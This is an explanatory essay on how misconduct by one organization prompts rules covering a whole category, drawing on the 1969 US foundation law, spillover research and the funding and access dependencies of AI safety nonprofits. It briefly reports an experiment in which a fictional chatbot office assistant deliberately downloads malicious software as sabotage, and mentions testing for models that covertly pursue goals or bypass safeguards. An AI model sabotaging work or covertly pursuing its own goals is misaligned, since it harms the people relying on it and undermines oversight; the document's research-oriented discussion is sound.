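# When one actor's misconduct leads to rules that restrict a whole category of organizations

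## What it means for one actor's misconduct to restrict a category

In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation, a large American grant-maker, gave travel and study grants worth more than $130,000 to eight former aides of Senator Robert F. Kennedy after his assassination. The grants raised suspicion at congressional hearings in 1969 because they looked too much like political favors. The tax law that President Nixon signed that December required every private foundation in the country to get the tax agency's advance approval for how it chose individual grantees, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*.

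A *category-wide rule* is a law, policy or enforcement practice that applies to every organization of a kind, whatever its own conduct. The kind is usually an *organizational form*, a recognized type of organization whose members outsiders presume to be alike, such as private foundations or crypto exchanges. The *trigger* is the publicized misconduct, accident or collapse that precedes the rule. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it also covers organizations or acts that do not cause the harm its makers want to stop. *Collateral damage* is the burden that an over-inclusive rule places on organizations that did not cause the problem.

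Lawmakers sometimes choose over-inclusion knowingly, so an over-inclusive rule is not necessarily a mistake. A 1950 US law let foundations do business with their own donors as long as the terms were fair. The tax lawyer Thomas Troyer explains in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000) that this standard proved difficult and expensive to administer, so Congress later banned nearly all such deals, including fair ones. A flat ban spares officials from arguing over each deal.

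An event can precede a rule without triggering it, and the usual examples have different causes. Crypto companies faced tougher enforcement after fraud brought down the exchange FTX in 2022. The US government paused funding for some virus research in 2014 after accidents in federal laboratories. Tax officials began flagging applications from open-source software groups in 2010, and the lawyer Aaron Williamson reports in *FOSS Nonprofits* that the reason never became clear. The cause affects what we can infer about the rest of the category. An accident may reveal a hazard that every laboratory of the same type shares, while one executive's fraud is weaker evidence about competitors. If no trigger is known, the case can illustrate how officials treat a suspect category, but it cannot count as an example of one actor's misconduct harming others.

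### From misconduct to rule

The process can pass through six stages, though a given case may stop early or skip one.

1. **Misconduct becomes public.** A newspaper, a bankruptcy, a hearing or an official report brings it to people outside the organization.
2. **Observers generalize.** They treat the organization as a sample of its form. Others of that form may then suffer *spillover*, which is harm to an organization's standing or business from another's misconduct. Spillover needs no rule and can fade without one.
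3. **Someone with power writes or enforces a rule.** A legislature passes a statute, an agency changes how it reads applications, a research funder attaches a condition to its grants, or a prosecutor looks for new targets. Sometimes the result is a *moratorium*, a temporary stop on an activity.
4. **The wording fixes who falls under the rule.** Definitions matter here, and so do *exemptions*, the passages that take a defined group or activity out of a rule's reach. The foundation restrictions of 1950 started from all charities and then excepted churches, schools and publicly supported organizations, on the theory that such "public" bodies were unlikely to commit the abuses in question.
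5. **Private parties apply it more widely.** Banks, insurers, online platforms and donors often lose more by accepting a doubtful case than by turning away a good one. The result is *overcompliance*: they refuse more customers, grants or research than the rule requires.
6. **Lawmakers, agencies or courts later narrow the rule, or they do not.** American foundations still operate under the basic framework of 1969, which many of their leaders at first saw as a threat to their existence.

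The fifth stage can begin before the third has finished. In June 2026, while a House committee was investigating how some tax-exempt groups get their money, advocates for nonprofits were already warning of a chilling effect on legitimate organizations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax-Exempts Worry Fresh Scrutiny Will Make Donors Flee* (2026). These advocates have a stake in the outcome, and their warning isn't based on any measurement of lost donations. The effect is plausible, though, because nervous donors can stop giving before any law is passed.

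### When a wide rule counts as collateral damage

A rule that binds a whole sector causes collateral damage when it burdens organizations that neither committed the abuse nor were likely to. The rule's breadth alone is not enough, because if the abuse was common in the sector, the rule is a response to the sector's own conduct.

The words "nor were likely to" matter because a clean record may only mean that an organization has not yet been tempted, or that nobody has looked. Abuse is likely when an organization shares a feature with the offender that bears on the harm, such as control by one person, a particular financial incentive or the handling of the same dangerous material. A shared name or tax category is much weaker evidence.

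The table applies the test to the 1969 rule on grants to individuals, which covers private foundations but not other charities. The organizations in the table are invented. "Harmful" means that the organization committed the abuse or was likely to.

| | Harmful | Not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule covers it** | The rule reaches its target: a foundation that gives fellowships to its president's political friends | Collateral damage: a foundation that has always picked its scholars by open competition and must now seek approval |
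| **The rule does not cover it** | A gap: another kind of charity that hands out the same favors | The rule rightly leaves it alone: another kind of charity with an open competition |

One statute can contain both rules that pass the test and rules that fail it, so the test has to be applied to each provision separately. Troyer defends the core financial restrictions of 1969 as a response to serious abuses that the Treasury had documented, although only among a minority of foundations. He is much more critical of the rules on grants to individuals, which he traces to "an exceedingly small set of cases" and to a general distrust of foundations in Congress. Troyer is not neutral, since he discloses that he helped draft the Treasury report that produced the core restrictions, and the rules he criticizes were not among its main proposals. His distinction is still sound, whether or not he is right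 about any particular provision.

The test sets no numerical threshold for "common" abuse. Nobody can say in general whether abuse by a tenth of a sector is enough, and the answer probably ought to vary with the burden the rule imposes. Requiring a short annual form from everyone may be a fair response to misconduct by a few, but a ban on the activity would need far better evidence that the others were likely to commit the same misconduct.

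### US nonprofit categories

Much of American law on nonprofits attaches to legal categories, so a small difference in status can decide whether a rule reaches an organization.

Nonprofit status comes from state law and does not automatically exempt an organization from federal income tax, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption*. A nonprofit generally may not distribute its assets to the people who control it. To be tax-exempt, it must also fit one of the types in the federal tax code. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) puts the number of types at more than thirty.

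The best-known type, named after section 501(c)(3) of the code, covers organizations with charitable, scientific, educational, religious and certain other purposes. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from taxable income. One of the listed purposes, "testing for public safety", seems to fit groups that test AI models, but it would be a poor choice for a group that relies on donations. Troyer notes that gifts to organizations in that class have never been deductible.

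In return, a 501(c)(3) organization may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities. That phrase has no fixed meaning, but most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) gives this limit as 20 percent of the first $500,000 of spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the remainder, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying without owing tax on that amount. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities have chosen the numerical limit. Some contact with lawmakers may not count as lobbying at all, including nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and "self-defense" lobbying on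 bills that affect the organization's own existence or status. A charity facing a category-wide rule therefore has more room to argue against it than the general limit suggests.

Every 501(c)(3) organization is either a *public charity* or a *private foundation*. Public charities get more of their support from the general public or government. Private foundations are typically controlled by a family or another small group and get their money from a few sources and investment income. They face extra restrictions and penalty taxes because they are less open to public scrutiny, according to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*. They owe tax on any lobbying expenditure. The law presumes that a new 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it shows otherwise, so a young research group with two or three large donors has reason to check its classification.

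The IRS allows a *501(c)(4)* organization, or social welfare organization, to make lobbying its primary activity. Donors generally cannot deduct their gifts, and a 501(c)(4) that lobbies cannot receive federal grants, even if it lobbies with its own money. A charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status through too much lobbying may not then become a 501(c)(4). Many causes therefore run both from the start, a charity for research and education and a sister group for lobbying. If the two share managers or money, the charity's exemption can be at risk if its resources end up paying for political activity that the law forbids it.

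A *501(c)(6)* organization is a business league or trade association. It promotes its members' common business interest and must have meaningful support from them, under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*. It too may lobby without a set limit.

Congress has wide power over all these categories. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limits on charities, reasoning that tax exemption resembles a cash grant to which Congress may attach conditions. The power has limits, and in 2021 the Court struck down a California regulation that required charities to disclose their major donors to the state. But a legislature that distrusts a class of nonprofits will usually find it easier to change the terms of their tax exemption than to ban their work.

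### AI safety nonprofits and what they depend on

An *AI safety nonprofit* is a nonprofit whose main work is research, testing or advocacy to reduce harm from advanced AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mostly does testing. It measures what the most advanced AI agents can do on a computer, and studies whether they might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone would notice. According to METR's *Privacy Notice*, it is a 501(c)(3) organization. The Center for AI Safety, also a 501(c)(3), works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It and the separate Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that advocates public policies, are an example of the paired structure.

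Organizations with other legal forms do similar work. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly pursue their own goals, began under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that houses other people's projects. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors but writes a public mission into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It is therefore no longer an AI safety nonprofit, although it still evaluates models for the same developers. A new restriction on outside testers would apply to both Apollo and METR, but Apollo would be exempt from one that covered only 501(c)(3) groups.

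The Frontier Model Forum is an example of the opposite mismatch. It is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, but its member companies fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a 501(c)(6) that does not lobby. A legislator angry at AI companies might well want a rule to cover organizations like this, but a rule that applied to all nonprofits working on AI would also cover groups that accept no company money.

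These groups depend mainly on donations, and on the tax status that makes donations attractive. METR's income comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. The policy protects METR's independence but excludes many of the people who know the subject best and could afford to give, so if the remaining donors were scared off, their money would be hard to replace.

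Testers also need access to models. METR uses large amounts of free computing credit from AI developers, and some of its assessments rely on nonpublic systems or information. Deeper access lets a tester find dangers that a shallow test would miss, but it makes a leak more harmful. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they discuss it by code name. Apollo went further in a 2026 pilot, placing six people within OpenAI for four months with access close to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Developers can withdraw access where it is voluntary, so a serious leak by one evaluator could lead them to shut out the others without any new law.

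The last dependency is legal permission to test. Much safety testing involves trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by persuading it to bypass its safeguards or by letting it attack a mock computer network. A developer's terms of use may forbid such attempts, and laws against computer misuse may prohibit some of them. An agreement with the developer provides consent, but a group without one has to rely on tolerance or on a *safe harbor*, a promise that people who follow stated conditions will not be punished for an otherwise risky act.

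## How blame spreads to similar organizations

Few people look closely at every insurer, charity or laboratory they deal with. Judging each one by its category saves effort and is often accurate enough, so people treat one member's misconduct as evidence about the others. If they deal with any of those others, the easiest response is often to leave.

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her fund company has done what a disgraced competitor did, and that she would lose 10,000 kronor if it had. Her expected loss is 100 kronor. She is better off staying if moving her money costs 500 kronor, but better off leaving if moving is free, even though she is 99 percent sure the company is honest. If she leaves, the company loses her business, but she has no reason to take that loss into account.

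Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, divide the process into two judgments. Investors extend the offender's guilt to its industry, and they judge how well each company in it fits the suspicion. An analyst they interviewed described looking at other companies to "check if they could also have possibly done similar things". This suspicion has some basis, since companies in one industry often share incentives, advisers and habits, but people can define the category too broadly.

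How far people spread blame from one member of a group to the rest seems to depend on how well they can tell the members apart. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) ran two preregistered experiments, reported in *The AI Double Standard*. In the first, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either followed normal procedure or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Reading about the sabotage lowered their opinion of that kind of assistant in general, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. An AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs, but a human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humans.

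Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans because AIs are outsiders to them. They also describe earlier experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, in which an AI's mistakes in welfare decisions damaged the standing of other AIs more than a human's mistakes damaged the standing of other humans. The participants in all these experiments were judging imaginary cases and had nothing to lose by thinking badly of a whole group. Manoli and colleagues also didn't ask about the organizations that build or study AI, so evidence about organizations has to come from elsewhere, from people with something at stake.

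### Skandia's innocent competitors

In *Undeserved Loss* (2009), Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve studied how blame spread from Skandia, a large Swedish insurer, to similar organizations. Skandia had two scandals in the early 2000s, in which managers appeared to have enriched the company and themselves at customers' expense. It also ran funds in Sweden's new public pension system, where workers put part of their contributions into funds of their choice and could switch between funds free of charge. The researchers followed weekly trades in these funds from 2000 to 2004 to see where savers moved their money after each round of bad news.

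No customer of Skandia's funds was at risk, let alone customers of its competitors. The misconduct did not involve the pension funds, and a fund's investments belong to its savers, so a fund company cannot use them to pay its debts or its executives. The case is unusually informative because Swedish savers who left an innocent company's funds had no good reason to fear for their money, whereas customers who leave a failed bank's competitors may.

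The researchers distinguished three ways blame can spread. It can spread to organizations of the same form, as when an insurer's scandal hurts other insurers. It can also spread to organizations of any form that share the offender's visible traits. If the offender is a large company with many subsidiaries, other such companies may suffer. Finally, the misconduct may draw attention to a trait that people had previously ignored. After managers have enriched themselves at customers' expense, for instance, savers may begin to ask who owns a company and who supervises its managers. Paruchuri and Misangyi report that the Swedish savers did extend blame to organizations of other forms with similar characteristics. An AI safety nonprofit's different legal form therefore protects it only partly from blame for an AI company's misconduct, because the traits the two share also matter.

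Länsförsäkringar, a customer-owned insurance group, lost a net 95 million kronor, or 2.27 percent of its average assets in the pension system. FöreningsSparbanken, a savings bank that resembled Skandia much less, gained 199 million. Savers could not withdraw their money from the system before retirement, so money that left one fund had to go to another, and part of the bank's gain may have come from Skandia. Even so, the contrast is hard to explain as a general loss of faith in pension funds.

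A high quality rating did not protect a fund from withdrawals, even though a careful saver might use ratings to tell good funds from bad. Withdrawals followed press coverage of the scandals. The coverage contained no evidence against the funds savers were leaving, so they were apparently reacting to reminders of what Skandia had done.

A loss of 2.27 percent would not ruin a fund company, and it occurred where customers could leave for free. Customers who had to pay a penalty or find a new supplier would probably have left more slowly. The study also covers only one offender in one country, so other studies are needed to establish how general the pattern is.

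### Which bystanders investors punish

Paruchuri and Misangyi looked for spillover in American share prices. They took 84 occasions in 2004 on which a company announced that it would have to correct accounts containing irregularities, and followed 725 listed companies that had not been involved. For each one they calculated the *abnormal return*, the part of a share's movement that the market as a whole does not explain:

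abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

R is the share's actual return, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. If a share that usually matches the market falls 1 percent on a day when the market falls 0.7 percent, its abnormal return is −0.3 percent.

Over the day of the announcement and the day before it, companies in the offender's industry lost 0.27 percent relative to companies in other industries, which showed no effect. Paruchuri and Misangyi compare this with the average loss of 0.30 percent that Barnett and King reported in 2008 for chemical companies after an accident at one of them. Losses varied widely between cases.

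| Circumstances | Loss of companies in the offender's industry, relative to others |
|---|---|
| The offender has annual sales of about $1 billion or less | No significant loss |
| The bystander is of average size | 0.27% |
| The bystander is one standard deviation larger than average | 0.65% |
| The government is not investigating the offender | 0.31% |
| The government is already investigating the offender | No significant loss |
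| The bystander's chief executive does not chair its board | 0.59% |
| The bystander's chief executive also chairs its board | No significant loss |

Blame spreads more easily when the offender or the bystander is large, because investors know large companies better. A large offender seems more typical of its industry, and a large bystander comes to mind more readily as a member of it.

The result on investigations may arise because an official inquiry lets investors blame particular people, but the evidence for this appealing explanation is weak. Only about 6 percent of the observations involved an offender under investigation, and dismissing employees over the misconduct, which should work the same way, made no significant difference. The explanation gets some support from the finding that bystanders lost value when the offender had corrected its accounts voluntarily, but not when someone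 else had forced it to.

Good governance did not reliably protect bystanders. Companies with more independent directors lost more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Companies whose chief executive also chaired the board did better, although many governance specialists think that arrangement weakens supervision. Investors may have favored companies where one person seemed clearly in charge. As with the fund ratings in Sweden, outsiders relied on signals that were poor indicators of which organizations were sound.

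Bystanders' losses do not seem to come only from investors deciding that the whole industry was overvalued, a conclusion they could reach without suspecting anyone else of misconduct. Paruchuri and Misangyi looked separately at corrections that raised the offender's reported earnings or left them unchanged, which should not have hurt bystanders if valuation were the only concern. Bystanders still lost 0.45 percent in these cases, more than the overall average.

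These effects are small. For a company worth $1 billion, a 0.27 percent loss is $2.7 million. The statistical models account for less than half a percent of the variation in returns. The spillover is real on average but would be hard to see in any one company's share price.

Blame can also spread through business ties. Between 1999 and 2009, newspapers reported 29 investigations, lawsuits and violations at very large American companies that had a total of 178 publicly traded alliance partners, such as joint-venture partners and licensees. On the day of the news and the day after, the accused companies' shares lost 1.57 percent on average and their partners' shares lost 0.45 percent. The partners' estimated losses over the following month were much larger, from about 6 percent after breaches of administrative law to about 11 percent after criminal cases. But unrelated news is more likely to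 affect share prices over a month, and a partner's shares may also fall because it loses business when a joint project suffers, even if nobody thinks it did anything wrong.

In *"Crowd Contamination"?*, Wecker and Brauer (2023) examined how investors reacted to 8,802 misconduct allegations against American companies from 2007 to 2017. Share prices held up best when there had been a moderate number of earlier allegations against other companies, and worst when there had been none or very many. The news comes as a shock when there are no earlier allegations, while a long series of them makes a new one easier for investors to believe. The companies in this study were themselves accused, so the results do not measure harm to innocent companies, but they do suggest that after a long run of scandals in a field, whoever is accused next gets less benefit of the doubt.

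### When rivals gain

Naumovska and Lavie (2021), in *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct*, studied 242 listed American software companies between 1991 and 2001. In that period the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, took 16 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. Naumovska reports in *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* (INSEAD Knowledge) that over three days the accused companies lost about 31 percent of their value on average, and the others lost about 2 percent, or $78 million each.

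The researchers then measured how much each company's products overlapped with those of the accused, on a scale from 0 to 1, using 464 detailed product functions. As overlap rose from the average of about 0.26 to 0.59, losses grew by another half a percentage point. Losses shrank at higher overlap, and companies above about 0.9 gained. On average, five or six of an accused company's 76 or so rivals gained.

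Similarity to the offender makes a rival look guilty, but it also makes the rival a good substitute for customers who leave the offender. For most companies, the suspicion outweighs the extra business because they are similar enough to be blamed but not similar enough to take over the customers. More expert investors seem to recognize which rivals could benefit. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in rivals with high overlap, while banks and insurers did not. Spillover may therefore come partly from investors who use crude categories.

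The software results give reason to doubt that an official investigation of one company clears the names of others. Every accused company in the sample was facing the SEC, yet its peers still lost about seven times as much as the average bystander in Paruchuri and Misangyi's study. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two studies differ in industry, period and event, and software was an unusually volatile business in the 1990s.

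In one case involving restaurants, customers could easily distinguish the offender from its competitors. Paruchuri, Pollock and Kumar (*On the tip of the brain*, 2019) studied the reputations of Seattle-area restaurants after a 2015 E. coli outbreak at Chipotle, a Mexican-style food chain. Other Mexican restaurants near a Chipotle gained in reputation, but only while the outbreak was on people's minds. Restaurants of other types and Mexican restaurants further away did not gain. Paruchuri and colleagues think this happened because the failure came from practices that set Chipotle apart from its industry. They also cite Piazza and Jourdan's finding that American denominations seen as stricter about conduct gained members at the Catholic Church's expense during its sexual abuse scandals.

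Rivals seem to benefit when people still want the service, see a close substitute, and believe that the substitute lacks the fault. A rule made after the scandal may apply to those rivals anyway. A Mexican restaurant that gained customers from Chipotle would still have had to follow any new food-safety law for restaurants. Being similar to the offender can help an organization attract customers, but it also makes the organization more likely to be covered by a rule.

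### How long the damage lasts

Share prices recover quickly from some spillover. Paruchuri and Misangyi found no significant effect on bystanders when they widened their window from two days to five. The reputational gains in Seattle faded as news coverage did, and Swedish withdrawals tracked press coverage. Alliance partners' larger losses over a month suggest that spillover can last longer, but partners have a business relationship with the offender that ordinary bystanders lack.

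*What influences the duration of negative impacts from organizational deviance* (2016) found that, after misconduct by others in their industries, Chinese companies recovered from the association sooner if they had no political connections or were present in international markets. The paper's explanation is that these traits make a company look less like the offender. Political connections may well mean something different outside China, but resemblance to the offender also mattered in the Swedish evidence. To recover quickly, an organization has to differ from the offender in a way its audience already notices.

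A short spillover can have lasting consequences if someone with power acts before it fades. A statute passed in response stays in force until a legislature changes it, even if share prices recover within a week.

### From customers and investors to regulators

All this evidence on organizations concerns customers, investors and the public, but regulators and legislatures work under different conditions. A saver can leave one fund and keep another, while a legislature usually has to write general laws that cover both. Unlike a saver, a regulator can demand documents before acting. It must also often follow a set procedure, and it hears from organizations that oppose the rule. These differences could make officials either more or less inclined to generalize than the public, so the size of a market reaction is weak evidence of how likely a rule is.

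Some evidence links the spread of blame to new rules indirectly. Barnett and King attribute chemical companies' losses to investors' fear of tighter regulation. If they are right, investors expected one accident to lead to rules for the whole industry. Paruchuri and Misangyi doubt that this fear explains their own results, because rules against accounting misconduct rarely single out one industry. Lawmakers may also respond to the spillover itself, as when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 largely to restore investors' confidence in listed companies after the accounting fraud at Enron.

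*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) provides the broadest evidence on scandals and later rules. The researchers searched newspapers and legal records in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015 and identified 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 regulations. The regulations concerned financial reporting, corporate governance and investor protection, and included some voluntary conventions. They then tested whether past scandals help predict new regulation after accounting for past regulation, economic growth, inflation and financial crises.

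Scandals predicted later regulation overall, but not in every country or period. The link was significant in 14 of the 26 countries when each was tested separately. It was stronger in emerging markets and in countries with a weak rule of law, and absent in countries with a French legal tradition. It appeared after 1946 and vanished in the early 1970s. Hail and colleagues caution that the link may have persisted undetected, because scandals and regulations have both become so frequent since then that the test has less power to establish which comes first.

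Regulation also predicted later scandals. New rules may turn conduct that was once tolerated into a recognized offence, or companies may move their misconduct to areas the rules do not cover. Part of the correlation between scandals and rules could therefore come from a cycle in which each leads to the other. The statistics also do not show why a regulator acted, because they would look the same whether a conscientious official was fixing a problem or a politician was looking for a popular target.

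According to a review in Prospect of a book by Culpepper and Lee, polarization, disinformation and fragmented media can keep a scandal from changing policy. The review's example is the collapse of FTX and the regulation of cryptocurrency. When people have already made up their minds about a subject, a new scandal changes fewer opinions, and a legislature may do nothing even though the public thinks badly of the whole industry.

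No study appears to have tested whether heavier spillover makes a category-wide rule more likely. Hail and colleagues counted scandals and rules without measuring what happened to innocent organizations in between. The spillover studies measured those organizations' losses but did not cover any rules that followed. Most of what is known about how a scandal leads to a category-wide rule comes from histories of particular cases.

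## How a legislature turns a scandal into a general law: US foundations in 1969

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 changed the taxation of banks, oil wells, farms and much else, and most of it had nothing to do with foundations. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Tax Reform Act of 1969* (1970) counts some 41 categories of reform. The Treasury had proposed the most important foundation rules in 1965, before the Ford Foundation did anything to anger Congress. Some of the other rules roughly fit the way people often remember the whole set, as a response to scandal in which Congress punished every foundation for Ford's behavior.

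### Proposals without a trigger

Before 1969 a business owner could give company stock to a foundation he controlled, deduct the gift from his taxable income and still control the company. His family could later run the company through the foundation without owing estate tax on the donated stock. If the company paid no dividends, the foundation might have no income and could legally give nothing to charity. In 1960 Business Week wrote that the real motive behind most foundations was "keeping control of wealth (even while the wealth itself is given away)", as Troyer recounts in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*.

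Congress had known about such arrangements for years. In 1950 the House voted to ban most deals between foundations and their donors, but the Senate replaced the ban with a requirement that the terms be fair. In 1964 senators were interested enough in foundations to threaten to hold up a major tax bill, and the Treasury got it moving again by promising them a study.

For that study the Treasury Department (1965) surveyed about 1,300 foundations, including all those with assets of $10 million or more. It found serious faults in a minority and proposed banning *self-dealing*, which covers nearly all transactions between a foundation and its donors, its managers or their relatives. It also proposed barring foundations from owning 20 percent or more of an unrelated business. The survey had found 213 holdings of that size, about half of which had produced no income for charity in the year studied.

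A third proposal was a minimum *payout*, the amount a foundation must spend on charity each year. A foundation that only made grants would have to spend whichever was larger, its income or a fixed percentage of its assets:

required payout = max(I, p × A)

The Treasury proposed that a foundation spend each year at least its income or a set percentage of the value of its investments, whichever was larger. It suggested 3 to 3.5 percent, and Congress eventually chose 6. Under the old law, a foundation with $10 million in stock that paid no dividends could spend nothing. The Treasury's formula would have required it to spend at least $300,000 a year, and the 1969 Act required $600,000 once the rule had fully taken effect.

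These proposals waited four years. Congressman Wright Patman of Texas, the best-known critic of foundations, thought them far too mild. He had been publishing reports on foundation misdeeds since 1962, and many of his colleagues disliked him. Troyer recalls that the Treasury's first draft gave Patman generous credit, but the Treasury cut this to one footnote in tiny type after a senior congressional tax aide warned that any link to him would ruin the proposals' chances. During the wait, Treasury and congressional staff worked out penalties for breaking the rules. The main existing penalty, loss of tax exemption, was so drastic that officials rarely used it. By the spring of 1969 the staff had a system of graduated taxes ready.

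Foundations behaved much the same in 1969 as in 1965, but the politics of tax had changed. In January 1969 the Treasury secretary told Congress how successfully some rich people avoided tax. For 1966, 154 people with incomes of at least $200,000 had paid no federal income tax. The House Ways and Means Committee, where tax bills begin, called hearings on tax reform and put foundations first on its list.

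### What the hearings added

*The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) notes that the New York Times reported the Ford Foundation's grants to Robert Kennedy's former aides less than a week before the hearings opened in February. Patman testified first. On the second day, Congressman John Rooney of Brooklyn complained that a challenger, Frederick Richmond, had used his own foundation to campaign against him by visiting churches and community groups and announcing grants to them. Rooney warned his colleagues that the same thing could happen in their districts.

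McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, appeared on the third day. He defended the Kennedy grants as educational, although Ford's press release had said that they offered up to a year of leisure. The committee also asked about a $175,000 grant that Ford had made in 1967 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group, partly to register voters. That November, Cleveland elected its first Black mayor, Carl Stokes, by 1,851 votes. *The Ford Foundation, the 1967 Cleveland Mayoral Election* (2021), from the Capital Research Center, a think tank critical of large foundations, cites a history that credits more than 25,000 new registrations mainly to Ford's money. About three-quarters of those registered were Black. The new registrations were more than thirteen times the winning margin, which helps explain why politicians thought Ford had influenced the result. Bundy said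 that Ford had never considered how the drive might affect any candidate.

Other foundation witnesses made matters worse. Most denied that anything was seriously wrong or argued that the tax agency could deal with a few offenders under existing law. The committee had the Treasury's examples of abuse in front of it, and Troyer remembers its members becoming more hostile with each denial. John D. Rockefeller III volunteered that he had owed no income tax since 1961 because of his charitable gifts, but had chosen to pay 5 to 10 percent anyway. A few weeks later the public learned that Supreme Court Justice Abe Fortas had accepted $20,000 a year from the family foundation of a financier who was later imprisoned for securities fraud. Fortas resigned in May.

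The table traces the main provisions to their origins, mostly as Troyer describes them.

| Provision of the 1969 Act | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Ban on self-dealing | The 1965 Treasury report, which revived the House's plan of 1950 |
| Minimum payout | The Treasury report, with a lower percentage |
| Limit on business holdings, generally 20 percent of a company's voting stock for a foundation and its insiders together | The Treasury report |
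| Penalties for investments that put a foundation's assets at risk | A minor proposal in the Treasury report |
| Limits on grants to individuals, including advance approval of selection procedures | Ford's grants to Robert Kennedy's former staff |
| Limits on paying for voter registration, with an exception for nonpartisan drives in five or more states | Ford's grant in Cleveland |
| Duty to monitor grants to organizations other than public charities | Careless handling of money by groups that Ford supported in a dispute over control of schools in Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a part of Brooklyn |
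| Tighter limits on lobbying | Apparently the same school dispute, and perhaps other Ford grants |
| Ban on spending to influence a particular election | Rooney's complaint about Richmond |
| Penalty for any spending that is not charitable | No single case; Congress thought existing law too loose |
| Tax of 4 percent on investment income | General distrust of foundations |
| Smaller tax deduction for giving a foundation property that has risen in value | General distrust of foundations |

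The table's links to Ford are less certain than its links to the Treasury. Anyone can check the Treasury links by comparing the Act with its 1965 report, but the official explanations of the law do not name the foundations that prompted each rule. Troyer bases his attributions on conversations at the time with people close to the legislation. Fishman gives the same origins for most of the rules, though he may have relied partly on Troyer.

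Distrust of foundations produced the investment tax without any particular case behind it. The tax applied on the same terms to all foundations, whether or not they had enriched their donors. The House committee described it as partly a fee for supervising foundations, and its bill set the rate at 7.5 percent. The Senate wanted a charge about half as large, and the two chambers settled on 4 percent. But the money went into the government's general revenue, and Congress never used it to pay for supervision.

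### Two explanations of the Act

The historian Stanley Katz, whom the Capital Research Center quotes, called the Act a congressional "backlash" against the Ford Foundation's involvement in public policy. Troyer argues that the central rules addressed problems Congress had been watching since the 1940s, and that the hearings led Congress to add the restrictions on what foundations may support and to make the law harsher.

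Ford's conduct best explains the rules on individual grants, voter registration and monitoring, and perhaps the one on lobbying. It cannot explain the self-dealing, payout and business rules, because the Treasury proposed them in 1965, before Bundy joined Ford. It also doesn't explain the ban on election spending, since Rooney's opponent had used a different foundation. Bundy's testimony probably contributed to the investment tax, but so did eight years of Patman's publicity, Rockefeller's testimony and the other witnesses' denials.

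Troyer worked on the Treasury report, so he has a reason to prefer an account that credits the Treasury with the best parts of the law. But the report confirms that its proposals came first, and the committee had already scheduled its hearings when the news about the Kennedy grants broke. His claim that Congress would otherwise have passed something more severe later is a guess.

Neither explanation accounts for the timing. The Treasury's proposals were already available in 1965, but Congress enacted them only in 1969, when public anger about tax avoidance gave it a reason to pass a large tax bill. Revelations about rich taxpayers in general therefore triggered the core rules. A category of organizations can face new rules after misconduct elsewhere if a proposal about it already exists and the new bill is a convenient place to put it. Knowing what legislative staff and agencies have already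 drafted helps in predicting what a legislature will do after a scandal.

Specialists had spent years on the prepared rules, which rested on a survey, while the committee wrote the improvised rules within months of hearing about a handful of grants. But prepared proposals are not always narrower or better than improvised ones. If Patman's ideas had been the only ones available in 1969, the prepared rules could have been much harsher.

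### Why the rules covered every foundation

The Treasury and Congress knew that most foundations had done nothing wrong. Troyer explains that they could not find a workable way to separate the abusive foundations from the rest. Any foundation could be controlled by one donor or family without outside oversight, and tax audits were rare. A few old foundations, such as Carnegie and Rockefeller, had more independent boards, but they were a small share of the total. This shared opportunity for abuse is a reasonable ground for the rules on self-dealing, payout and business holdings, because donor control makes abuses in those areas easier.

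This rationale is much weaker for the restrictions on lobbying and elections, since public charities can do both. Troyer writes that any reason Congress gave for the lobbying limit applied equally to public charities. Congress later loosened the lobbying rules for public charities but not for foundations. In 1987, Congress passed new rules on campaigning for all 501(c)(3) organizations after a House subcommittee found that several public charities had also intervened in campaigns.

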